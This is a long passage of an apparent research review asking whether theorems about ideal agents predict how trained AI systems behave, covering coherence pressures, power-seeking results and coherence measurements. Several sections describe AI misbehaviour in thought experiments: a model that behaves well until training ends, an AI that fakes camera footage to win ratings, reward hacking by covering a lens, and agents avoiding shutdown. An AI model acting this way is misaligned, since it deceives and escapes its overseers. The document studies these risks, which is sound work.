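A theorem about an ideal agent describes an end state. To show that this state is an attractor, we also need a process that moves systems towards it, a range of starting points from which the process works, and a speed. We can prove where the lowest point in a landscape is without knowing whether a marble will end up there. The marble may start on a slope that leads into a different valley, or it may roll so slowly that it takes a century to arrive. If each generation of AI models had 10% fewer inconsistencies than the one before, it would take seven generations to halve them.

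John Wentworth has proposed a research programme to fill part of this gap. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), he defines a selection theorem as any result about which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, training or market competition will favour. He counts the coherence theorems among them, but notes that such a theorem may show only that some other strategy dominates an incoherent one, without mentioning selection. We then expect selection to favour the dominating strategy, he says, all else equal. The phrase "all else equal" leaves the process, the starting points and the speed unspecified. Wentworth also thinks that the coherence theorems have the wrong form for real-world agents, and he asks for better ones.

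A reviewer of the post compared selection theorems to results about how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. The reviewer liked that the limit of a process is often easier to describe than any particular stage. But suppose one way of sorting *n* items takes 100 × *n* × log₂ *n* steps and another takes *n*² steps. The first is better in the limit, but only above roughly 1,000 items. With 100 items, it takes about 66,000 steps, while the second takes 10,000. We cannot tell from the limit which side of the crossover we are on.

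Some newer results do not rely on a limit. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent with a good average score on certain prediction tasks must have something like a model of its world, and it bounds how inaccurate that model can be. The proof turns each prediction into a choice between two bets. Suppose one bet succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. If the agent's success rate is 3% below the best achievable, it picks the worse bet 4% of the time. If the chances are 51% and 49%, an agent with the same shortfall picks the worse bet about three-quarters of the time. An agent that performs well must therefore make the distinctions that affect its score, but it can ignore the others.

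This result needs a much weaker bridge assumption than a theorem about perfect agents, because it applies to imperfect agents and accounts for how imperfect they are. But it concerns what an agent knows rather than what it wants, and it doesn't describe how training produces that knowledge or how quickly.

### Training on long tasks

The most direct argument that training leads to goals comes from Nate Soares. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) points out that a system carrying out a large engineering project will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw. If it switched to a different target at each obstacle, it would rarely finish anything. A system that succeeds must keep returning to the same target, and Soares defines "wanting" as this behaviour, whatever is going on inside the system. In this sense, we might say that a blender wanted to blend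 apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares adds that the system's target may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Similarly, people evolved goals that helped their ancestors reproduce, but they invented birth control. Such a system would treat a person trying to switch it off as another obstacle.

In the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that this stretches the word "want". A system that is good at finding ways to achieve X may be just as good at finding ways to achieve Y when asked. Its user can then change what it "wants" by changing the prompt, whereas arguments for AI danger depend on wants that people can't control or test. For example, an assistant might persist through many obstacles to book a trip on Monday, then persist just as much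 to cancel it on Tuesday because its user has changed plans, without showing any preference of its own about the trip.

Christiano still expected more powerful systems to want things. He thought a system that got high reward across many situations was likely to want reward itself, or something that was correlated with reward in training, and that this depended little on how long its tasks were.

A commenter answered on Soares's behalf that in a complicated world nobody can ask for a complete plan in advance. Even in chess, a program can't list all its moves before the game, so it has to keep running and responding, and developers have to align that running system. Another commenter replied that people could still ask it for one action at a time. For a six-month project, they could train an AI by having a person review each hour of its work and rate how promising it looked. The AI would then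 learn to take actions that look good to the reviewer rather than to pursue the outcome six months away. The commenter accepted that this might hurt performance, and that the reassurance would weaken if agents got most of their ability from reinforcement learning instead of from imitating people. Like Turner's exclusion of autonomous systems, that exception covers more models now than it did when the commenter wrote.

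This mechanism works through an identifiable process, and the argument that it makes a system persist within a task is strong. The further inference that the system will pursue a single goal across all its tasks is much weaker.

### Agents that repair themselves

Yudkowsky illustrates self-repair with a well-known puzzle about gambling. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Suppose you have the 10% chance of $1 million, and you pay a penny to switch to the 9% chance of $5 million. A ten-sided die then lands on the one number that leaves you with a chance to win. Your options are now a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, so you pay another penny to switch back. An agent that noticed this pattern could change its preferences to prevent it.

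For this to happen, the agent has to notice the loss, regard it as a loss, and be able to change itself. Some agents would have nothing to repair, such as EJT's agents with preferential gaps, which avoid dominated strategies when they know what trades are coming. Yudkowsky also allows for a system that becomes powerful by running fixed algorithms on huge amounts of hardware, while people prevent it from modifying itself or building successors. He thinks it would be difficult to keep a system in that state, but it might stay predictably incoherent.

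An agent can also repair one inconsistency and leave others in place. Someone who notices the wasted taxi fares can decide to stay in one city without working out a utility function for the rest of their life.

### Rivals that exploit mistakes

In his talk, Omohundro also describes competitors as a source of pressure. In a market, other agents profit by finding your irrationalities and taking your money, and competing species do something similar in evolution. He notes that both processes act only on weaknesses competitors are currently exploiting, so he expected self-improvement to go further.

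Evidence from humans suggests that this pressure is often weak. People have long been subject to evolution and markets, yet psychologists can still easily get them to express inconsistent preferences in the laboratory. One plausible reason is that a person who has lost $150 usually stops trading, which makes exploitation hard to sustain. AI systems might face quicker rivals and trade far more often. An agent that loses a cent on each of a million trades a day loses $10,000 a day, and someone will want to fix it. We should therefore expect more pressure on automated traders than on systems that rarely meet an adversary.

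Competition can also reward an agent for changing its values rather than single-mindedly pursuing its original goal. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the observation that an agent may gain by giving itself a desire for revenge, even at the expense of its other goals, and letting its rivals know, since they will then be afraid to harm it. This changes the agent's utility function. Partners may similarly prefer an agent that keeps its promises even when it would gain by breaking them.

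### Developers who pay for reliability

Customers want AI systems that finish what they start. According to a critical review of Soares's post, people worried about AI were reassured that language models did not try very hard to achieve long-term goals. People in the technology business saw this as a defect and set about fixing it, and the reassurance disappears as they succeed.

This pressure depends the least of the four on speculation about future systems, since developers are already applying it. But they are not paying for ideal agents, because customers also want systems that stay within a budget and stop when told to. The same reviewer points out that a system could have the goals of completing a long task and acting with integrity, and that the second might take priority when the two conflict. Whether training instils both goals probably depends on what developers can measure. They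 can check whether a system finished a task much more easily than how it would behave in a rare situation where finishing the task requires deceiving someone.

### How far the pull goes

The research group AI Impacts concludes in *Agency* that there is "probably a pressure" on anything with preferences to become more coherent. A simple model illustrates why this does not settle how coherent a system will become, though nobody has measured the quantities in the model.

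Let *x* be an agent's level of inconsistency. The agent loses *a*·*x* in resources because of its inconsistency, and it pays *b*/*x* in computation to keep the inconsistency down to *x*. Its total cost is

*a*·*x* + *b*/*x*

This total is lowest at *x* = √(*b*/*a*), where a slight further reduction in *x* would add as much to spending on computation as it cut from losses through inconsistency. With *b* = 1 and *a* = 100, the best level is 0.10, at which the agent loses 10 through inconsistency and spends 10 on computation. At 0.05, the loss would fall to 5 but the spending would double to 20. If *a* rises to 400, perhaps because rivals become more alert, the best level falls to 0.05. The agent does face pressure to become more consistent, but it stops short of zero inconsistency, and *a* has to quadruple each time *x* halves.

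Making computation easier has the same effect as raising the stakes. With *a* still at 100, cutting *b* to 0.25 also brings *x* down to 0.05. But a more capable system may have more preferences to reconcile. Ten preferences form 45 pairs that might conflict, and a thousand form 499,500. If *a* and *b* both quadruple, *x* stays at 0.10. Under this model, more capable systems will therefore be more coherent only if the losses from inconsistency grow faster than the difficulty of removing it.

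The result also depends on how the effort needed to remove inconsistency changes as less of it remains. If each unit took the same effort to remove, the agent would remove all of it whenever the benefit per unit exceeded that effort. The term *b*/*x* assumes that the last traces are extremely hard to remove, which fits Yudkowsky's view that perfect coherence would take more resources than an agent could have. It also fits his prediction, since the remaining inconsistencies may be too obscure for us to anticipate. And if the danger starts well before inconsistency reaches zero, it is not very reassuring that agents stop short of zero.

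### A different ideal to converge on

Perfect rationality is the wrong goal when computation is limited. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that a perfectly rational agent would have to choose the best action at every instant, which is impossible because choosing takes time. Getting the right answer eventually is not enough either, since a chess program that does so may take 10^50 times too long. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program is the best one its machine could run in its environment. They suspect, but have not proved, that programs designed to compute the ideal answer slowly are a poor starting point for finding the bounded-optimal program. That program may also be neither elegant nor illuminating.

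A bounded optimum can differ so much from an unbounded one that the unbounded one is not even an approximate guide to it. Russell and Subramanian cite a result about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. When the game is repeated for a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited computing power betray each other every time, because neither has anything to lose by betrayal in the last round, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the first. But if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, the two can reach an equilibrium of almost complete cooperation.

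Cognitive scientists have developed a similar idea called resource-rational analysis, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes as "optimality under constraints". As *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains, the agent's utility function includes the resources spent on thinking. Suppose each minute of thought costs the agent £1. It should think for another minute if that would improve the decision by £3, but stop if the minute after that would add only 50p. Some habits that look irrational may therefore be good uses of a limited brain.

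Omohundro wrote that a powerful system should aim for the best behaviour "for its level of resources". The claim that ideal agents are attractors is more believable if the ideal is limited in this way, but theorems about perfect agents then no longer describe what systems develop towards. The conclusions most likely to still apply are those that take little computation to act on, such as avoiding shutdown.

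Current models do not seem very close even to this more modest ideal. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models sets of six problems to solve on one shared budget of text or actions. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model used when it had no limit. They then worked out the best way to divide each budget, using the model's record when it attempted the same problems one at a time. The best division scored higher than the model did in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other.

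That standard has the benefit of hindsight, so we should expect the models to fall short of it. More strikingly, splitting the larger budget equally among the problems beat three of the six models when they had no tools. This comparison is also generous to the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within its share. Wang and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same general ability differed by up to 60.6 percentage points in the proportion of the best score they lost. Greater capability apparently does not guarantee better use of computation, although a single set of tests can't show whether models are improving.

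### The dispute over strong coherence

Training might also produce something other than an ideal agent. A writer with the username DragonGod argues this in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, but calls the argument low-confidence speculation. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if it has a fixed final goal and its decisions approximately maximise one unchanging utility function. Humans and other animals do not fit this description. Fear, play and friendship helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but people value these things for themselves, and to different degrees in different situations. DragonGod draws on shard theory, a proposal by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner that reinforcement strengthens many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain contexts. If trained networks develop the same way, they may settle into the context-dependent habits that Belrose and Pope also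 expect.

Another reason to expect habits is that they can save computation. An agent that keeps its goals separate from its skills has to work out which action serves its goals in each new case, whereas a habit stores the answer. Suppose planning an action takes 10 units of computation every time, while a habit takes 50 units to learn and 1 to use. From the sixth use onwards, the habit takes less computation in total.

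By the same arithmetic, planning is more efficient in situations that a system rarely meets. An efficient system might therefore rely on habit in familiar work and plan in new situations. Developers who tested it on ordinary tasks would see habitual behaviour, and could underestimate how single-mindedly it would act in unfamiliar ones.

One commenter replied to DragonGod that habits and coherence are compatible. An agent's various influences can stop interfering with one another, and the agent can resolve conflicts over the things it cares about, without becoming a maximiser of one utility function. Becoming one would require changes that conflict with its present values. DragonGod largely agreed, and asked another commenter whether they would take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of a single simple utility function. Most people would presumably refuse. Agents that start out with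 values like ours may therefore repair themselves only enough to remove obvious waste.

DragonGod also asked for experiments showing that systems become more coherent with longer training or larger size. Researchers can run such experiments, and a steady trend would be better evidence for an attractor than any of the theorems.

Another commenter pointed out that an agent could build a maximiser even if it would never turn itself into one. The maximiser's designers could put a capable but messy mind inside a loop that proposes plans, scores them against a fixed goal and carries out the best. The loop might be inefficient at first, but it would improve with effort. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a competent maximiser, and that the search processes that produce intelligent systems, such as training, don't produce maximisers. The commenter thought people or their AI systems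 might learn to design one within years.

That is hard to rule out, since it takes only one successful builder. But the argument is now a forecast that someone will both want to build such an agent and succeed, rather than a claim that ordinary training pulls systems towards ideal agency. The coherence theorems barely help us judge how likely that forecast is to come true.

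## The replies that ideal agents mark worst cases or directions

Defenders of arguments from ideal agents can say that the ideal agent is a worst case, which a safe design should withstand, or that it shows which way real systems will lean. These claims don't depend on training pulling systems towards the ideal. They are also weaker than a prediction that real systems will behave like ideal ones, so the poor record of such predictions counts less against them.

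### Moves that a strong player would not make

In his exchange with Ngo, Turner argued that if a training method would be dangerous when it worked perfectly, anyone who thinks it is safe in practice needs a strong explanation of why training will stop short of the dangerous behaviour. He never claimed that trained agents would be optimal.

Suppose developers reward a cleaning robot for how little dirt its camera sees. It would get the most reward by covering the lens. An ordinary robot might never try this and so learn to clean, which might satisfy its developers. But its good behaviour depends on not discovering that option, and a training method that explored more widely could lead it to cover the lens. Developers who had to answer Turner's question would notice this problem before they improved the exploration.

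Turner also argued that we can rule out some behaviour without predicting the rest. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was confident that Kasparov would not allow a checkmate in two moves. Similarly, he argued that a superintelligent system that wanted only paperclips would not keep people alive to trade with them, because it could get more by taking their resources and could work this out as well as we can.

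He knew that this reasoning can go wrong. Suppose some convoluted series of actions would give unlimited power to anyone who performed it. For almost every goal, the optimal policy would begin with that series, but no real agent would find it. Shutdown is different, because even we can see that an agent can achieve most goals better if it stays on. So a conclusion about optimal agents applies to a real agent only when the better option is easy enough for it to find. This condition answers much of Ngo's complaint that an optimal policy is a lookup table rather than a skill.

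This reply doesn't address his doubts about goals. Kasparov avoids being checkmated quickly because he is skilled and also wants to win. Against a small child, he might let himself be checkmated.

### Thought experiments as a source of forecasts

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives ideal agents a more modest role in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022). In *More Is Different for AI*, his introduction to the series, he observes that most discussions of how machine learning could fail start from either existing systems or humans. Thought experiments, such as imagining a perfect optimiser, are a third starting point and have their own weaknesses.

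Steinhardt distrusts extrapolation from existing systems because machine learning has often changed qualitatively as it scaled up. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium that Enrico Fermi built in Chicago. The pile would do nothing with 56 layers, but with 57 it would, if unsupervised, consume itself within two hours and kill everyone nearby. Someone extrapolating from the first 56 layers would have expected nothing from the next one. Fermi could predict the change because he had a theory of the reaction and could measure how close it was to the threshold. Steinhardt thinks AI researchers currently lack both a comparable theory and a comparable way to measure.

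In *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), he imagines a model that perfectly optimises its own reward over the long run, while its developers train it on a different reward. In his example, one action earns the model one point a round, and the action its developers want earns it nothing. If the model takes the action that earns it a point in the first round of training, training then changes it into a model that does what the developers want. If it does what they want for ten rounds, training doesn't change it, and it can earn 1,000 points over the next 1,000 rounds of use. A patient optimiser would therefore behave well until training ended. This is the scheming that Carlsmith discusses, and here it follows from the assumption of perfect optimisation.

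Steinhardt doesn't expect the thought experiment to play out as described. A model that wanted what its developers want would score just as well in training, so inductive bias determines which model they get. A misaligned model would also be unlikely to maximise an explicit reward function, since most agents, including humans, do not. These doubts only partly reassured him, because the outcome would still depend on an inductive bias that nobody understands. The thought experiment made him more interested in supervising how models reach their answers and in studying "drives" that might lead a model to make long-term plans. He also wanted to test whether larger models behave worse in unfamiliar situations, although the evidence he had in early 2022 suggested that they behave better.

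He puts numbers on his general view in *Anchor weights for ML*. Current machine learning gets a weight of 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2, while humans get only 0.3, partly because they are a single example. He considers a ratio of 5 to 1 between current systems and thought experiments indefensible in either direction. If current systems, complex systems and thought experiments suggested probabilities of 5%, 20% and 60% for some kind of failure, his weights would give an average of about 22%. Without the thought experiments, the average would be about 11%.

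One commenter found it hard to assign weights without a specific question, since future systems will probably be like humans in some respects and unlike them in others. The same applies to ideal agents, which may be a fair guide to whether a capable system will notice that shutdown would interrupt its work but a poor guide to whether it will mind. Steinhardt agreed that it is better to discuss concrete disagreements, but thought the weights would at least expose people who rely almost entirely on one source.

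### Designing against every plausible failure

Paul Christiano uses worst cases in his research. In *My research methodology*, he looks for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment, meaning a system that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Each time he finds such a story, he changes the method or looks for a new one. He also rejects any method that would leave careful developers unable to compete with careless ones.

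One method Christiano considers trains an AI to predict what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best predicted rating. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the people do, and it finds a plan that quietly acquires influence and uses it to make the cameras show fictional events. Those events look better than any real future, so the AI chooses this plan. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually, but far from certain. He rejects the method because, for his purposes, a failure story only has to be plausible.

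He allows strange stories but not impossible ones. In one of them, an AI predicts events by simulating the world in minute physical detail. He dropped this version after noticing that it can't work when the computer running the simulation is part of the world it simulates. He kept a more complicated version, in which the AI uses concepts that are merely unfamiliar to people.

Critics object that the models in these stories reason in much simpler ways than a real network does. Christiano replies that if an alignment technique fails for simple reasoning, he doubts it will work for complicated reasoning, and that he has never seen a proposal that works because a model is messy. This reply makes its own bridge assumption, that a technique good enough for real systems will also handle the simple cases. We shouldn't take that for granted, because training methods often work well on real data and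 fail on examples that theorists construct.

### A hard problem that training solved anyway

Worst-case results have their own track record in machine learning, on both generalisation and training. Generalisation bounds allowed for the worst rule a network could encode and gave little information about the rules it learned.

In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with only three units. Two receive the input, and the third combines their outputs. Each unit outputs yes or no, depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights fit a given set of training examples. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

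The difficulty comes from the number of ways two units can share the job of rejecting examples. Suppose the third unit answers yes exactly when both of the others do. For each example whose correct answer is no, at least one of those two must then answer no. The obvious method is to try every way of dividing these rejections between them, but there are about a million ways with 20 such examples and about 10^30 with 100.

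Developers now routinely train networks with billions of weights, which someone who treated this theorem as a forecast would have thought hopeless. The theorem is still true. If most computer scientists are right, every fast method fails on some sets of examples, but sets of photographs or sentences need not be among them. Developers also use far more units than the minimum, which makes good weights easier to find, and they accept a small error instead of requiring a perfect fit. Blum and Rivest themselves described a case in which a more powerful network made training easier.

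This history weakens Turner's demand for an explanation. In 1990, a sceptic could have asked for a strong explanation of why training would avoid the hard cases. Nobody had one, and training worked anyway. So a missing explanation is a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the worst case will happen.

### When something searches for the worst case

Nobody chose photographs to defeat gradient descent. The AI in Christiano's story, however, searches for the plan with the highest rating, and a plan that fools the raters can beat every honest one. Even if such plans are rare, a thorough enough search will almost certainly find one. Suppose one plan in a million fools the raters and these plans get the highest ratings. An AI that considers 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while an AI that considers ten million has a 99.995% chance.

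Maier and colleagues generalise this concern. They argue that training always leaves some gap between what developers want and what the system optimises, and that strong optimisation is liable to exploit it. Since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they conclude that developers must limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems. Their premises support caution, but if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell where to set the limit either, unless they set it very low.

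The case for a safeguard also depends on its cost. Suppose one costs £1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of £1 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss without it is above 0.1%, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% should both buy it. If the safeguard costs £200 million, the threshold rises to 20%, and only the second person should buy it. A worst case can therefore justify cheap safeguards when we have only a rough idea of the probability. Expensive ones, such as a long pause in development, require a better estimate, which has to come from something other than the worst case.

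We can't get that estimate from Christiano's odds. He guessed a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story. The remaining 50–75% is not his probability of catastrophe, because a strategy with a plausible failure story might never fail in practice.

### How far a direction survives

The claim that an ideal agent shows a direction is about what is likely. If ideal agents avoid shutdown more often than chance would suggest, agents that only partly resemble them should too, but by a smaller margin.

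In the earlier example with shutdown and three other end states, avoiding shutdown was optimal for 75% of reward functions. Suppose a clumsy agent acts optimally 60% of the time, and otherwise picks at random between shutting down and carrying on. It avoids shutdown with probability

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65

An agent that acts optimally only 10% of the time still avoids shutdown in 52.5% of cases. The margin over 50% shrinks as the agent gets worse and disappears only when it chooses entirely at random. So the fact that no real agent is optimal doesn't count against the predicted direction.

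But the calculation assumes that mistakes are equally likely to go either way. Developers could design the agent to shut down whenever it was unsure what to do. If it was unsure 40% of the time, it would avoid shutdown in 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of cases, which is less than half.

It also assumes that training draws goals evenly. Let *p* be the probability that training produces a goal for which shutdown is best, and let *q* be the proportion of the time that the agent acts optimally. If its mistakes are random, it avoids shutdown with probability

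1/2 + *q* × (1/2 − *p*)

If training is equally likely to put the highest value on each of the four end states, *p* is 1/4. If it is three times as likely to put the highest value on shutdown as on any particular one of the others, *p* is 1/2, and the agent avoids shutdown half the time, however competent it is. If it is nine times as likely to favour shutdown, *p* is 3/4, and the clumsy agent avoids shutdown 35% of the time, compared with only 25% for a perfect one.

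In this model, greater competence strengthens whatever tendency the agent's goals already have. The direction of that tendency depends on *p*, which the theorem about optimal agents doesn't specify.

### Agents that can be pointed at different outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later proved a more general result, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, that does not assume agents are optimal. It applies to procedures whose choices depend on adjustable settings, such as the values they assign to outcomes. A procedure is retargetable from a set *A* to a set *B* if, whenever its settings lead it to choose from *A*, there are *n* ways to rearrange them that each make it choose from *B* instead, and no rearranged setting turns up twice. They prove that, for such a procedure, at least *n* times as many of the permitted rearrangements of any setting favour *B* as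 favour *A*.

In their example, Pac-Man dies if he goes left, where a ghost is waiting, but can reach an apple or a cherry if he goes right. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. An agent that picks the highest-valued outcome chooses death in two of the six and fruit in the other four. The counts are the same for an agent that picks the lowest-valued outcome. An agent that ignores the values and picks an outcome at random survives two-thirds of the time. The theorem doesn't apply to a "stubborn" agent that goes to the ghost whatever its settings are.

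The perverse agent shows how little competence the theorem requires. The theorem is therefore very general, but it still only counts settings. Turning that count into a probability requires the same assumption as before, that settings are drawn evenly.

Whether an agent values actions or final outcomes can even reverse the direction of the tendency. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that every action except climbing down a ladder leads to death. An agent that values actions for their own sake will die under most settings of its values, because four of its five options are fatal. An agent that values final outcomes will usually survive, because most outcomes require it to be alive. The tendency to survive therefore depends on the agent choosing actions for their distant results. Turner and Tadepalli find agents that value actions for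 their own sake less worrying, but also expect them to be less useful.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are more retargetable, meaning that changing the rewards more easily changes what the agent does. DQN, an early method, could not train an agent to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards could not send the agent anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later method, explores much more of the game. Suppose an agent stays in the first room because it values the key there more than a sword in another room. If it knows the way to the sword, swapping the two values will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli thought the agents of 2022 were not dangerous because they couldn't learn the complicated behaviour needed to keep their designers from switching them off.

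Developers want retargetable methods because they need training to respond to the rewards they choose. A method that can produce many harmful agents may also be easier to direct toward a harmless goal.

Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that if a procedure favours survival under most settings in the limit of infinite running time, then under mild conditions it will already do so after some finite time. This is easy to see for one finite collection of settings with no ties, because each setting eventually leads to its final choice. But the argument doesn't show how long that takes. The neural tangent kernel proof required quadrillions of units, and "some finite time" might be just as remote from practice.

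### Goals that the training data leave open

Krakovna and Kramar still assume an optimal agent, but one that pursues some goal compatible with its training instead of the reward its developers chose. We can swap the values that such a goal assigns to states the agent never visited in training without changing how the agent would have behaved during training.

Their proof swaps the value of shutdown with the value of another new state. The agent collects the value of shutdown once, but it can visit the other state repeatedly. Suppose the agent takes three steps to reach that state and can then stay there. With a discount rate of 0.9, its future visits are worth 8.1 times as much as a single visit on the next step. If the agent originally chose shutdown, shutdown must have had the higher value. The swap gives that value to the state the agent can keep visiting, so it now stays on. With a discount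 rate of 0.5, the future visits are worth only half as much as a single visit on the next step, and the argument fails.

The swaps are hard to reconcile with how networks generalise, because a network doesn't usually learn a separate value for every state. If it learned in training to defer to its operators, it might do so in many new states at once, and changing the value of one state at a time would not represent the goals that training could plausibly produce. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but it pursued that goal consistently across new states. Generalising in this way could lead a network to favour shutdown or oppose it, depending on what it has learned.

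Thorstad distinguishes seeking some power from disempowering humanity. This distinction applies to both results, which concern only avoiding shutdown or keeping options open.

### How much a capable agent must know

A different kind of theorem gives an explicit margin of error for imperfect agents. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that can achieve goals of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, such as the steps of a repair. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as mending a machine or finding an engineer. The agent's failure rate, δ, is relative to the best possible agent, so if δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best agent could.

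A world model here means a set of estimates of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that we can recover such estimates from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

They do this by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. As a simplified example, suppose a robot is about to push a door 100 times. It must first commit to the door opening either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent robot will choose whichever is more likely. If we repeat the question with other numbers and see where its choice changes, we can estimate how often the door opens.

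The table gives the largest possible error for several agents.

| Sub-goals, *n* | Failure rate, δ | True probability, *P* | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have a fairly accurate world model if it can do so on goals with a thousand sub-goals. Rare events are an exception. In the last row, the error could be twice the true probability, so the agent might treat a 1% risk as if it did not exist. An agent that is good only at short goals might know very little. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next step needs no world model at all, even if it is optimal.

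This result avoids part of the criticism of limit arguments, because we can measure *n* and δ for a particular agent and calculate the resulting bound. With a limit theorem alone, we can't tell how close to the limit an agent has to be. Richens and colleagues also don't assume that the agent is optimal or has coherent preferences. But a bound can be finite and still useless, as the vacuous generalisation bounds were, so this one also has to be small for agents that people might build.

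Real agents may not meet that requirement, because the failure rate has to hold for every goal used in the proof. If an agent completely fails at even one of them, δ is 1 and the bound becomes infinite. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, however much training it had. A simplified version of their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The conclusion held in this very small world even though the agents did not meet the requirement.

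The original theorem also assumes that the world has finitely many states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can observe all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds that the agent can observe only in part. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, cites the theorem as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models. This claim goes beyond the original proof, because such agents use software and websites that they can observe only in part and whose rules can change.

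Like Nayebi's theorem, this one concerns an agent's knowledge, not its goals. Richens and colleagues think the result could help with safety, because people might extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans.

The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. A permanent shutdown breaks this condition because the agent cannot return from it. So the theorem does not directly establish even that a capable agent must know what shutting down would do.

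## Whether more capable models are more coherent

If ideal agency is an attractor, more capable models should score higher on some measure of coherence. The same prediction follows from the weaker claim that ideal agents show a direction. DragonGod asked for experiments on this, and researchers have run some, but they have used "coherence" to mean several different things, only some of which resemble the coherence in the theorems.

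### A survey about hot messes

In a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Humans seem to be the most intelligent animals on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. He thought that many fears about AI depend on the unstated assumption that a superintelligent system would consistently pursue one goal.

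Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by asking 14 scientists for their opinions. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, institutions and models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

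The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that clever behaviour can look incoherent to people who don't understand it. For example, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, even though we can explain less of what it does.

He also acknowledged that a less coherent agent might be more effective. Suppose an agent's effectiveness is its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it uses coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 and a share of 80% has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 and a share of 40% has an effectiveness of 40. Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore suggests asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. A commenter on the *Notes*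 observed that humans control what happens to gorillas despite sabotaging themselves.

These are good reasons not to infer from the survey that AI will be safe. The survey is also only slight evidence against the attractor claim, since it records the impressions of eleven raters.

### Splitting a model's errors in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team, which did the work in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is the error in its average answer, and *variance* is how widely its answers scatter around that average. They then calculated

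error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Scores range from 0, for a model that makes the same mistake every time, to 1, for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average. Hägele and colleagues expected a system that consistently pursued the wrong goal to show mostly bias, and an incoherent "hot mess" to show mostly variance.

For example, suppose two models are each asked repeatedly to write a program that should pass two tests. The first model's programs always pass the first test and fail the second. The second model's programs pass each test half the time. Both models average 50%. The first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0%. The second model's bias² and variance are both 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 50%.

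The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were leading reasoning models or close to it in the summer of 2025. The tasks were:

- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions;
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge;
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result;
- questions about AI risk, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective.

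On the science questions, Hägele and colleagues let the leading models assign a probability to each option. A model that was uncertain between two answers could therefore consistently split the probability between them, instead of switching from one answer to the other across attempts.

### Longer reasoning and more actions

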